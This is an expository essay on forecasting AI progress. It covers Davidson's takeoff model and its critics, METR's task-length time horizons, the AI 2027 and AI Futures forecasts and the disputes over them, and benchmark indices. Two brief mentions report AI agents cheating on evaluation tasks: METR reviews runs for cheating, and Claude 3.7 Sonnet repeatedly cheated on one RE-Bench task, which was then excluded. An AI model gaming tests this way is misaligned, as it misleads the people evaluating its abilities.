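Davidson ran 10,000 simulations with randomly drawn parameters. Among those that reached full automation by 2100, the median time from 20% to 100% automation was 2.9 years. A tenth took less than 0.8 years and another tenth took more than 12.5. The median is shorter than the five years he got from his best guesses, partly because he discarded parameter combinations that implied AI could already automate more of the economy than it did. That lowered the median gap to 3.3 powers of ten. Some simulations also made AI research easier to automate than other work, so AI was already speeding up its own development when takeoff began. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the model's mathematical summary, reports a median of 3.6 years from another run.

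The median date for full automation was 2043, ten years earlier than in Cotra's model with the same distribution of training requirements. Davidson attributed most of the difference to AI speeding up research and economic growth before full automation. When he lowered the median training requirement from about 10³⁶ to 10³¹ FLOP, the median date moved to 2033 or 2034 and takeoff shortened to 1.7 years.

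His personal forecast also had a median of three years, but with a wider range. He gave a 10% chance to a takeoff shorter than about four months and a 10% chance to one longer than 20 years. The short end allows for a sudden jump in ability that the model can't represent, and the long end allows for delays in using AI and in gathering training data.

Davidson expected the step from full automation to superintelligence to take less than a year. Part of his reasoning is that training an AI takes much more compute than running it. Suppose 20,000 researchers now double algorithmic efficiency every two years, which is 40,000 researcher-years of work, and that the next doubling after full automation is 100 times harder. A company that spent four months on a training run of 10³² FLOP could use a tenth of the same hardware to run 100 million AI researchers. They would do the four million researcher-years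 of work in about two weeks if they could divide it up perfectly and never had to wait for experiments, though Davidson allowed about a month.

### Objections to the model

In Davidson's model, a wider gap makes takeoff longer but brings full automation sooner, which surprises many readers. The unsigned review *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* notes how often this result comes up and asks for an explicit warning each time. This happens because Davidson sets the requirement for full automation separately. If that requirement stays at 10³⁶ FLOP, a wider gap means AI can do the first 20% of tasks with less compute, so it starts to speed up research earlier. Davidson accepted this result and concluded that avoiding full automation before 2060 would probably require both a very high training requirement and a narrow gap.

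The way the code spaces out the tasks has a less defensible effect. If a forecaster decides that the hardest tasks need 1,000 times more compute than Davidson thought, but leaves the 20% threshold unchanged, the code stretches the whole distribution. This lowers the requirement for automating 5% of tasks about twelvefold. The surge in AI investment then starts 2.5 years earlier, even though the forecaster has not changed their view of the easy tasks. Davidson argues that if tasks vary widely in difficulty above the 20% mark, they probably do below it too. That is plausible, but a user of the model might not notice the assumption. If the compute requirements for the easy tasks are held fixed, takeoff in this example takes 11 years instead of 8.6.

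Changing one parameter at a time can also mislead, because whatever makes the last tasks hard to automate may also make it harder for AI to compensate for scarce human work in research. Davidson's model can represent this, but only if the user changes both parameters. With a gap of seven powers of ten, a tighter research bottleneck, and no way to make up for a smaller training run by letting AI think longer, full automation comes later than in his best-guess scenario, so a slow takeoff doesn't always mean that full automation arrives early.

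The reviewer's main objection concerned the size of the gap. The relevant distance is between the easiest and hardest paid tasks, and AI's progress within a single field such as Go is weak evidence of it. The reviewer also thought that Davidson was averaging numbers that were lower limits. If one line of evidence shows that the gap is at least two powers of ten and another shows that it is at least five, the answer is at least five. Learning by trial and error might also need several powers of ten more compute than learning from text, which could put the total above eight. Davidson concedes in the full report that evidence from brains and from single fields underestimates the gap, but he still used a weighted average to help him arrive at four. The reviewer has the better argument on this point, and a larger gap would lengthen the takeoff Davidson forecasts.

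Another argument for a longer takeoff is that AI took decades to go from amateur to champion level in chess and Go. Davidson included this in his own case against a fast takeoff, but noted that those fields had less investment and no help from AI, and that the range that matters economically is narrower because weak amateurs don't get paid to play. In his January 2023 post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he added that machines may already have automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks people did in 1700, mostly in farming, without coming close to automating the rest. AI might likewise take over a fifth of today's tasks with methods that can't do the others.

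Davidson's model has no lag between developing AI and using it, and people whose tasks are automated immediately move to other work. The reviewer argued that runaway growth is only possible if such lags shrink towards zero. Davidson replied that he had partly allowed for them by counting only tasks that organisations could hand over within a year. He also expected short lags in AI research, because it faces less regulation than products for the public and because AI is more likely to automate parts of its workers' jobs than to eliminate those jobs entirely. He still lengthened his estimate of takeoff by about 30%, mainly to allow for delays and the work of gathering data.

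The reviewer did not expect a slow takeoff overall, and saw a good chance that takeoff would come sooner and run faster than Davidson forecast, because a new technique might suddenly make AI much more capable. The reviewer also questioned whether a single number can describe algorithmic efficiency. When researchers replaced an older type of language model, the LSTM, with the transformer, the advantage grew with the size of the training run. The reviewer calculated that the transformer's advantage would grow about 150-fold between 10²⁴ and 10³⁶ FLOP. Three improvements of this kind would multiply to a factor of several million, or more than six powers of ten, which is larger than Davidson's whole gap. A forecaster who measured algorithmic progress only on small models would miss this gain.

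Finally, the reviewer suggested starting the model in 2012 to see how well it would have predicted the next ten years. The test would be imperfect because Davidson had chosen some parameters to fit that period. It could still check the model's predictions about the growth of effective compute, but not about the feedback from automation, which had barely begun.

### How fast effective compute has grown

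The clearest error so far is in the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. Davidson followed Cotra in assuming that algorithms for fully general AI double in efficiency about every two and a half years, which he called conservative. The slides estimate that algorithms had doubled in efficiency about every nine months over the previous decade (0.4 orders of magnitude a year). Davidson's model therefore repeated what Alexander considered Cotra's largest error. Davidson had estimated that a faster rate would bring full automation two to five years earlier and shorten takeoff.

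The slides add another 0.5 powers of ten a year from higher spending and 0.1 from cheaper compute, bringing total growth to about one power of ten a year, twice the rate in the simplified case above. At that rate, a gap of four powers of ten would take four years to close without any feedback, and 1.6 years if feedback made takeoff 2.5 times as fast.

The slides adjust this trend. They assume that spending growth slows to 0.3 powers of ten a year as budgets and chip supplies run into limits, while AI's help doubles the pace of algorithmic progress to 0.8 and the rate at which compute gets cheaper to 0.2. Total growth is then 1.3 powers of ten a year, so closing a gap of 3.5 takes just under three years. This is close to the median of Davidson's simulations, but it relies on faster initial growth and much less acceleration. The agreement between the two medians is therefore weak evidence that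 three years is right.

Spending growth could also slow before takeoff starts. In 2022, Davidson estimated that the largest training run could grow 1,000- to 10,000-fold just by using more of the world's existing chips, but that by 2030 only a 10- to 100-fold increase would remain. OpenAI's spending projections also imply slower compute growth from about 2028. If AI reaches the 20% threshold after that, companies will have less room for the sudden increase in scale that produces many of Davidson's shortest takeoffs.

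A newer model, *GATE* (2025), deals with part of this problem. It keeps the feedback between automation and research but adds adjustment costs, which make it expensive to expand computing and other equipment quickly. In the model's documentation, Epoch AI recommends using it to study broad patterns and warns that its numerical predictions are much less reliable.

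## The length of tasks AI can complete

Davidson had to guess how much effective compute AI would need to automate a fifth of cognitive tasks, because in 2023 nobody had tracked AI's abilities on a single scale over many years. METR's time horizon has given forecasters such a record since March 2025, measuring what AI can do instead of what goes into building it. The AI Futures Project has based its forecasts of automated coding on this record.

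### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures the length of a task by timing people. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to do self-contained tasks that a computer can score. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, METR counts it as a two-hour task. For some tasks, METR has no reliable timings and uses an expert's estimate.

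An AI agent, meaning a model with software that lets it use tools, then attempts each task six times. That makes about 1,000 runs, and reviewers check suspicious ones for cheating. METR fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve to the results, with the logarithm of human time on the horizontal axis:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)ᵏ)

Here *t* is how long the task takes a human, *h* is the 50% time horizon (the task length at which the model's chance of success is one half), and *k* sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. In METR's 2025 data, the 80% time horizon was about a fifth of the 50% one, which implies a *k* of about 0.86. With that *k*, a model with a 50% time horizon of five hours has an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 20% chance of completing a 25-hour one.

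A 50% chance of success can be an average over tasks with very different success rates. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a time horizon of two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an AI can work unattended. Agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can complete. The human times come from people new to each problem. METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire could do in two hours, since someone who already knew the project would often be quicker.

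### The trend and its error bars

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* originally reported a time horizon of two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. That is a 1,500-fold rise, or between ten and eleven doublings in six years, which fits METR's estimate of one doubling every seven months. METR also tried a straight line and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date, but both fitted much worse than an exponential. It rejected a curve that levels off because growth had shown no sign of slowing and tiny differences in the data would have produced very different ceilings.

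The pace then picked up. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) estimated that the time horizon had doubled about every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025, compared with 210 days historically. In January 2026, METR moved to a larger set of tasks and recalculated the trend. It found that the time horizon had doubled every 196.5 days over the whole record, but every 130.8 days since 2023. The slower rate multiplies the time horizon by 3.6 each year, and the faster one by almost 7.

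By then the time horizons of the best models were getting hard to measure. Cotra, who had joined METR, discussed the problem in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026). Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026, had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Those limits are 3.6 doublings apart, or about 16 months of progress at the recent rate. The newsletter Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein stressing that the measurement is "extremely noisy."

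The interval is so wide because METR had only 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 completed 14 of them at least some of the time, including four that it completed reliably. To find the length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. In May 2026, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Long tasks are scarce because they take a lot of work to make. A LessWrong discussion, *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, mentions that METR's researchers spent several years of combined work on human timings for their two main task sets and still had gaps. It predicts that the difficulty will grow exponentially with task length. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. After Opus 4.6, she expected it to exceed 100 hours but doubted that METR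 could build the tasks to confirm it.

METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models lagged on work that requires judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

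The effect of this uncertainty on a forecast depends on whether it changes the height of the trend line or its slope. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis while allowing for errors in the human times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The time horizons could all be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would shift a forecast date by about five months at the recent growth rate. METR may also have timed stronger experts on the harder tasks, which could bias the slope. Long tasks would then look shorter than they are for a typical expert, and true growth would be faster than METR's estimate.

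The scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to test whether tasks get steadily harder for AI as they take people longer. They mostly do, but the difficulty hardly changes between two and 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This flat stretch may explain some of the rapid growth before December 2024, when o1 reached 39 minutes, but it can't explain why growth stayed fast in 2025, because the best models had already passed 30 minutes.

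### From a time horizon to a date

Suppose that the best model has a 50% time horizon of 16 hours and that automating all coding requires a time horizon of 2,000 hours, or one working year. The time horizon must rise 125-fold, which is about seven doublings. Seven doublings take two and a half years at 131 days each, or three years and nine months at 196 days each. A forecaster counting from May 2026 would therefore predict automated coding in late 2028 or early 2030. If the model had to succeed 80% of the time instead, and its 80% time horizon were a fifth as long, reaching 2,000 hours would take another 2.3 doublings, or 10 to 15 more months.

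The AI Futures Project used a more elaborate version of this calculation for AI 2027, its April 2025 scenario in which AI automates coding in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent within about a year. Lifland and Jurkovic started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and an initial doubling time of 4.5 months. If AI does not speed up AI research, their two thresholds for a superhuman coder give the following times on the exponential and superexponential curves.

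| Forecaster | Required time horizon | Doublings | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic | 1.5 months (250 hours) | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| Lifland | 10 years (20,000 hours) | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |

They added four months for making the AI 30 times faster and cheaper than a human engineer, and subtracted about one because companies have better models internally than they release. With Lifland's values, the forecast starting from March 2025 is mid-2031 on the exponential curve and mid-2028 on the superexponential one.

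With the same central values, the full model gave much earlier dates, September 2028 or January 2027, mostly because of the assumption that AI would greatly speed up its own development along the way. In simulations with randomly drawn parameters, both forecasters had a median of 2027, but Lifland's 80% range extended to 2039 and Jurkovic's to 2033. Neither fully trusted the result, and after considering factors outside the model and a separate method based on a benchmark, Lifland put the median at 2030 and Jurkovic at 2028.

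### How long is long enough?

In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland named two major limitations of forecasts based on the time horizon: people disagree wildly about how capable an AI must be to automate coding, and it is very hard to determine the shape of a superexponential curve.

Kokotajlo wondered whether an 80% time horizon of one month would be enough or whether the horizon would need to be 100 years. These thresholds are about ten doublings apart, which would take 3.7 years at the recent pace and 5.5 years at the long-run one. The choice of threshold alone can therefore move a forecast date further than the choice between METR's two doubling times does in the example above.

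The range is wide partly because METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. They come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and they require no knowledge of earlier conversations or a large existing codebase. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running automatic tests. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of six months on real work, and to allow for this difference he translated that into ten years on tasks like METR's. This twentyfold increase adds more than four doublings to the required time horizon. The poor results on judgement in November 2026 support some adjustment but don't show how large it should be.

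Cotra suggested that a much shorter time horizon might be enough because long projects can be divided into shorter tasks. Teams routinely divide a month-long project among several people, though they can't usefully divide the debugging of one failing test. Most software projects that take years may therefore consist of many tasks that take a few weeks, just as a school test with a hundred questions consists of a hundred very short tasks. If so, agents that could reliably do 80 hours of work might be able to complete projects of any size by handing parts to each other. She doubted that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

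### Does each doubling get easier?

Cotra's argument also implies that the curve would bend upwards. If long projects are mostly collections of shorter tasks, a small improvement on the shorter tasks could let AI complete very long projects. One of her colleagues suggested measuring how long a large team would need for a task, rather than how long one person would need. The two times have been similar for METR's tasks so far but could diverge for longer ones.

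Lifland has a related intuition that going from one-minute tasks to five-minute tasks requires many new skills, but that an AI that can handle a 100-year task needs little more to handle a 500-year task, because it already knows how to plan, notice its mistakes and change course. When he later set the parameter for a newer model, he first wrote down how hard he thought various jumps in task length would be, then looked for a curve that roughly matched. He gave past data only a little weight, because his belief that the curve must eventually bend didn't come from the data.

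The forecast depends heavily on how quickly the doubling time shrinks. In the example that starts from a 16-hour time horizon, suppose the first doubling takes 131 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The time horizon then reaches a working year after 1.9 years and becomes infinite after 3.6. If each doubling takes only 1% less time, the time horizon reaches a working year after 2.4 years, almost as late as on an exponential curve, and becomes infinite after 36. Both curves are superexponential, but the second could be indistinguishable from an exponential in several years of noisy measurements.

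Under METR's definition, the time horizon also doesn't have to become infinite, even for an AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length. AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, pointed out that METR times only the people who succeed. If one person in 10,000 can do a task, and that person takes an hour, METR counts it as a one-hour task. An AI that completed such tasks 30% of the time would be far more reliable than people, yet its 50% time horizon would be under an hour. Lifland agreed that this was unintuitive and preferred a definition in which every human eventually finishes.

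A shrinking *k* in METR's formula could be an early sign of superexponential growth. If AI is getting better at long tasks relative to short ones, success should fall less steeply as tasks get longer, which would make *k* smaller. Lifland expected *k* to shrink eventually but said this did not seem to have started. The faster growth since 2024 is weak evidence of a superexponential trend. Kokotajlo noted that progress sped up at the same time on other benchmarks, which nobody expects to follow a superexponential curve.

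The recent acceleration also makes the choice of curve less important for his forecast. A doubling time of four months fits the data since 2024 better than the long-run figure does, and at that rate an exponential curve reaches full coding automation in 2030 instead of 2034.

### The dispute over the AI 2027 model

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, is the most detailed attack on the forecast, and much of it concerns the superexponential curve. A reader who had experimented with the simulation wrote in *The practical value of flawed models* that he also found the curve suspicious and had set its probability to about zero.

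Lifland's superexponential curve is suspect because the date it gives barely depends on how capable AI is today. All its doublings together take 45 months, so if Claude 3.7 Sonnet had managed only 15-second tasks instead of 15-minute ones, the date would have moved by less than four months. On the exponential curve, it would have moved by more than two years. Lifland answered that anyone who enters a much lower starting point should also lower the probability of superexponential growth, since the arguments for it are stronger at long time horizons. That is reasonable, but users of the original simulation had to make this correction themselves.

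Lifland had changed this in May 2025, before the critique appeared, by making superexponential growth more likely as the time horizon rises. Together with other corrections, this change moved the time horizon model's median from August 2027 to February 2029. titotal thought most of the objections still applied to the new version.

Lifland, replying for himself and Kokotajlo, acknowledged several mistakes and paid titotal $500 for finding them. He maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, though he later added that the corrections might significantly change the median. Another defence was that most rival forecasts would fare worse under the same scrutiny. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, the blogger Zvi observed that most claims about the future of AI turn out to be guesses when anyone asks where the numbers came from. This is a fair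 point about the standard of debate, but it isn't evidence for the 2027 date.

### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the group replaced its AI 2027 forecasts with the AI Futures Model. The new model still starts from METR's trend and a guess about the time horizon an AI needs to be an Automated Coder, but it plots time horizon against the logarithm of effective compute instead of calendar time. It then converts the required time horizon into an amount of effective compute and simulates when a company will reach that amount.

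Effective compute grows as companies buy more chips and improve their software. In the model, software improves through what the group calls research effort, which depends on how many experiments a company can run and how well it chooses them. Research effort accumulates over time, and, as in Davidson's model, each further software improvement takes more of it. AI that writes code lets researchers run experiments faster, so increases in the time horizon contribute to further increases.

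Once AI has automated coding, compute for experiments becomes the main bottleneck. Lifland recalled that, in the model, even unlimited coding labour would speed up research only about 15-fold. Further acceleration has to come from "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them. The model tracks this skill separately until AI becomes a Superhuman AI Researcher.

From then on, AI does all the research. Whether progress keeps accelerating without more chips depends on how much a tenfold gain in software efficiency improves AI's research taste, and on how much more accumulated research the next tenfold gain requires. If taste improves faster than the requirement grows, each gain comes sooner than the last. The forecast no longer uses the time horizon directly at this stage, so METR's data can help predict when coding will be automated but are little help in predicting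 how fast AI will progress afterward.

With Lifland's central parameters, the new model's date for a superhuman coder was December 2031. That is three and a quarter years later than the AI 2027 model's date with an exponential curve and five years later than its date with a superexponential one. The AI Futures Project breaks down the five-year difference roughly as follows.

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
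| New parameter estimates, mostly for the time horizon | 1 year |
| Less help from AI before it has automated coding | 2 years |
| Slower growth in compute and research staff | 1 year |
| Including compute for experiments as a limit on research | 1 year |

The two-year item corrects two mistakes in the AI 2027 model. The model ignored diminishing returns by assuming that if AI doubled the speed of research, software would keep improving twice as fast indefinitely. It also overestimated how much AI would speed up research before becoming a superhuman coder. If AI speeds up research by a factor of 1.1 today and 8.5 once it is a superhuman coder, the speed-up halfway there was supposed to be 1.87, but an error in the code made it 3.06. The new model assumes an even smaller speed-up during this period than the old one would have with the error fixed.

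The five-year delay came mainly from changes in the group's assumptions about how research turns into better AI. Only about seven months of it came from METR's measurements, which showed the 80% time horizon growing more slowly than Lifland's old parameters had implied. The group still extrapolated the same quantity with the same kind of curve. Lifland became more confident in that curve, which titotal had criticized, and raised the probability of superexponential growth from 45% to about 90%.

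Lifland's own parameters gave a median of late 2030 for full coding automation, but he moved it to mid-2032 to allow for undiscovered mistakes and possible shortages of training data. He put a 10% chance on a date before mid-2027 and a 10% chance on one after 2085. The group began making further parameter changes in April 2026.

### Calendar time or compute

Lifland used effective compute because investment in chips and the number of AI researchers can't keep growing at their current rates for many more years. AI that does research itself could counteract the resulting slowdown.

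Whitfill and colleagues derived their link between the time horizon and compute by assuming that the time horizon depends on effective compute, and that algorithms improve as companies spend more compute on experiments. In the long run this leads to a simple rule:

growth of time horizon = *e* × (1 + *r*) × growth of compute

When training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same, the time horizon rises by *e*%. Each 1% of additional experimental compute eventually raises algorithmic efficiency by *r*%. The paper estimates that *e* is 0.454 and *r* is 0.95, so the time horizon grows 0.89 times as fast as compute. If compute grows fourfold a year, the time horizon doubles every 6.8 months, close to METR's original estimate. If compute only doubles each year, the time horizon takes almost 14 months to double.

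To test part of this rule, they compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, because each family shares the same algorithms. Over a roughly 10,000-fold range of training compute, the logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. The trend flattened somewhat for the largest models, though less so after the researchers corrected for how efficiently each model used its compute. They considered the evidence supportive but not decisive. If the flattening is real, a compute slowdown would delay a one-week time horizon by seven years instead of two.

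The delay is greater for longer tasks and higher success rates because most of the progress towards these harder thresholds comes after OpenAI's projected slowdown, whereas a model may reach an easier threshold before it.

Compute and the time horizon both grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025, so a straight line on a logarithmic scale fits either one, and the historical record can't settle which axis is better. The recent acceleration is hard to reconcile with a strict link to compute. On the estimates above, compute would have to grow almost ninefold a year for the time horizon to double every 131 days. But Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, thought it most likely that no company had completed a training run much larger than that of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. They were very unsure of this, and companies may have expanded their experiments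 much faster than their largest training runs. Even so, better training methods probably contributed more to the acceleration than a strict link to compute allows.

The rule also excludes the feedback at the centre of the AI Futures Model. Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute limits algorithmic progress, so adding researchers, whether human or AI, doesn't help. Including human staff barely changes their result, with a halving of compute growth reducing time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But the number of AI researchers could grow far faster than human staff ever has. If AI labour can substitute for some of the missing compute, their forecast of 2033 for one-month tasks is too late. Both models extrapolate the time horizon against compute, but they differ on whether more labour can produce better algorithms.

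### How AI 2027's predictions have held up

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened. AI had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace, averaged over the scenario's numerical predictions. By July 2026 more data had raised their preliminary estimate to about 75%.

Whether the time horizon did better than the average depends on which prediction it is compared with. METR's 80% time horizon had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the April 2025 model that matched the scenario's dates. But it had grown at only 0.66 times the pace of a different curve, drawn by mistake, in a graph the group had published. That graph was the best-known picture of the forecast, and readers who judged the forecast by it would reasonably conclude that progress was well behind schedule.

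The scenario's other predictions varied in accuracy. OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, was 74.5% in mid-2025, below the predicted 85%. AI also helped researchers less than predicted, largely because the group had overestimated this help at the start. This shortfall matters more for the scenario's dates than a close match on the time horizon, because the AI 2027 model relied on such help to bring coding automation forward by years.

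AI 2027 placed the whole takeoff, from automated coding to superintelligence, in 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that at 65% of the predicted pace, it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The same arithmetic at 75% gives roughly August 2027 to the end of 2028. When they used the AI Futures Model to allow for slower growth in compute and staff, the 65% dates moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

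## Benchmark scores and the choice of scale

METR's time horizons are based on one organisation's tasks, too few of which are long. Benchmarks offer far more data. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and a model's score is usually the percentage it gets right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

### One benchmark at a time

A percentage can't keep doubling, because it can't exceed 100%. Benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shaped logistic curve. They rise slowly while almost every question is too hard, then steeply, and level off when few unsolved questions remain. Forecasters can straighten this curve by converting each score into log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 73% has about 1, 88% about 2 and 95% about 3.

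Suppose the best score on a benchmark rises from 50% to 73% in a year. If the log-odds keep growing by one a year, the score will reach 95% after two more years. A forecaster who instead draws a straight line through the same two percentages adds another 23 points a year and expects 95% after only one more year.

The logistic curve is usually the better guess, but it requires estimating the ceiling, which may be below 100%. SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, probably has errors in 5% to 10% of its problems, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Together, the models Epoch AI had run on the benchmark had solved 87% of its problems.

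A single benchmark is also useful only for a short time. Benchmarks tend to reach their ceiling within one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*. Before scores start to rise, a benchmark can't be used to compare weak models. GPT-2 was much more capable than the first GPT, but both would score zero on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

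The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) joins many short-lived benchmarks into one long series. It combined 41 of them when Epoch AI wrote its *Overview* of the index. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. Each model has one number for its capability, and each benchmark has one for its difficulty and one for its slope:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

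A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The score rises from there towards 100% as capability increases and falls towards zero as it decreases. The log-odds of the score equal the slope multiplied by the difference between capability and difficulty.

The slope describes how sharply a benchmark separates models of similar ability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4 points. To raise its score from 20% to 80%, a model must gain about 35 index points on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21.

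Epoch AI chooses the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores. It can therefore compare two models that have no test in common, as long as other models' scores link their tests, either directly or through a chain of other tests. The formula contains no release dates or compute figures, so any regular growth over time comes from the scores and the assumed curve.

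The units are arbitrary. Adding ten points to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A score of 150 is therefore not 15% better than a score of 130, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C.

Reducing a model to one number works fairly well because models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and 0.68 even between benchmarks from different fields. But Anthropic's Claude models tend to score higher than the formula predicts on SWE-bench Verified and lower on GeoBench, which involves images.

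The paper behind the index uses a different scale, on which the best models gained 0.55 units a year from 2023. On that scale, GPT-5 is 0.68 to 0.84 units above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, depending on which release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is used. The published index puts the two models 20 points apart, so 0.55 units a year is roughly 15 points a year (13 to 16).

The trend hardly depends on which benchmarks the index includes. When the researchers repeatedly dropped some at random, 95% of the estimates fell between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year. But the best fit using two straight lines shows growth rising from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year in April 2024. A forecast made in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year, when reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, took over the top places. Growth in Anthropic's own version of the index accelerated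 again in 2026.

The researchers also tested whether the index could reveal an acceleration as it happened. In simulated data where the rate of progress suddenly doubled, their method usually detected the change within two or three months. But it also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none, so an apparent acceleration in the index is only a reason to look for other evidence.

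### From a benchmark to a job

The second method behind AI 2027, called benchmarks-and-gaps, estimates when AI will be able to do an engineer's job. Forecasters can't infer that date from a high benchmark score alone, so Lifland and Jurkovic first predicted when AI would reach the practical limit of one benchmark, then added the time needed to close each remaining gap between that benchmark and real work.

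They used RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine learning problems built by METR, such as speeding up a piece of code. The starting code scores 0 and an expert's solution scores 1, so a solution better than the expert's scores above 1. They left out two of the seven tasks, one because models could succeed by luck and one because Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept cheating on it. They defined saturation as a score of 1.5, which is higher than about 95% of human attempts and roughly the level of the best human.

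A logistic curve with a ceiling of about 2.0 put the RE-Bench score at 1.5 sometime in 2026, and moving the ceiling by 0.25 moved that date by around half a year. By the end of 2025 the best recorded score had risen to 1.13, from 0.61 a year earlier. A logistic curve through those two scores with a ceiling of 2.0 reaches 1.5 in about October 2026. Lowering the ceiling to 1.67, the average of the limits that RE-Bench's creators estimated for each task, delays that to about February 2027. The comparison between the two scores is rough because the newer one covers only five of the tasks.

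Even an AI that saturates RE-Bench is solving short, tidy problems that are scored instantly. The forecasters therefore listed a series of harder milestones, each adding one difficulty to the one before, and estimated how many months of progress each would take at the pace of 2024. The table gives the median estimates, including those of professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch.

| What AI must add | Lifland (months) | Jurkovic (months) | FutureSearch (months) |
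|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Very large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Work without ready-made tests or clear instructions | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| An AI company's own specialised projects | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Much greater speed at lower cost | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything the list overlooks | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
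| Sum of the medians | 43 | 33 | 75 |

The simulation draws each gap at random and shortens the total as AI starts to speed up research. Its median date for a superhuman coder was 2027 with Jurkovic's inputs, 2028 with Lifland's and 2032 with FutureSearch's. Corrections in May 2025 moved Lifland's median to 2030.

Nearly all of this disagreement comes from the gaps. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, which explains FutureSearch's reasoning, broadly accepts the saturation date. The forecasters extrapolated the same benchmark along similar curves, yet their final dates were up to five years apart. The benchmark covers only the first year or two of the forecast, and most of the gaps after it have no measured trend. For example, the forecasters estimated the difficulty of working without tests from how much AI's RE-Bench results fell when it could no longer pick the best of several attempts. Lifland's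 80% range for that gap ran from less than a month to almost four years.

*Comments on AI 2027* objects that people are bad at listing what a job requires, so each time AI closes the known gaps, they discover new ones. The reply was that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from the final goal, although people once believed that a machine would need general intelligence to play chess well. The row for overlooked difficulties allows for such discoveries, but the size of that allowance is a guess, and FutureSearch's is almost five times Jurkovic's.

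### Forecasting through an intermediate measure

Near-term benchmark forecasts are easier to check. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025) compared six ways of making them. Two methods predicted the score directly, one from a model's release date and the other from its training compute. The other four first predicted a general measure of ability from the date or compute, then used that measure to predict the score.

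One general measure was the first principal component of the benchmark results, the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between models. The other was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where users see two models' answers and choose the better one. The researchers fitted each method to older models and tested it on newer ones, using 38 models and six benchmarks. The table shows the typical error for the best models, in percentage points.

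| Intermediate measure | Starting from release date | Starting from compute |
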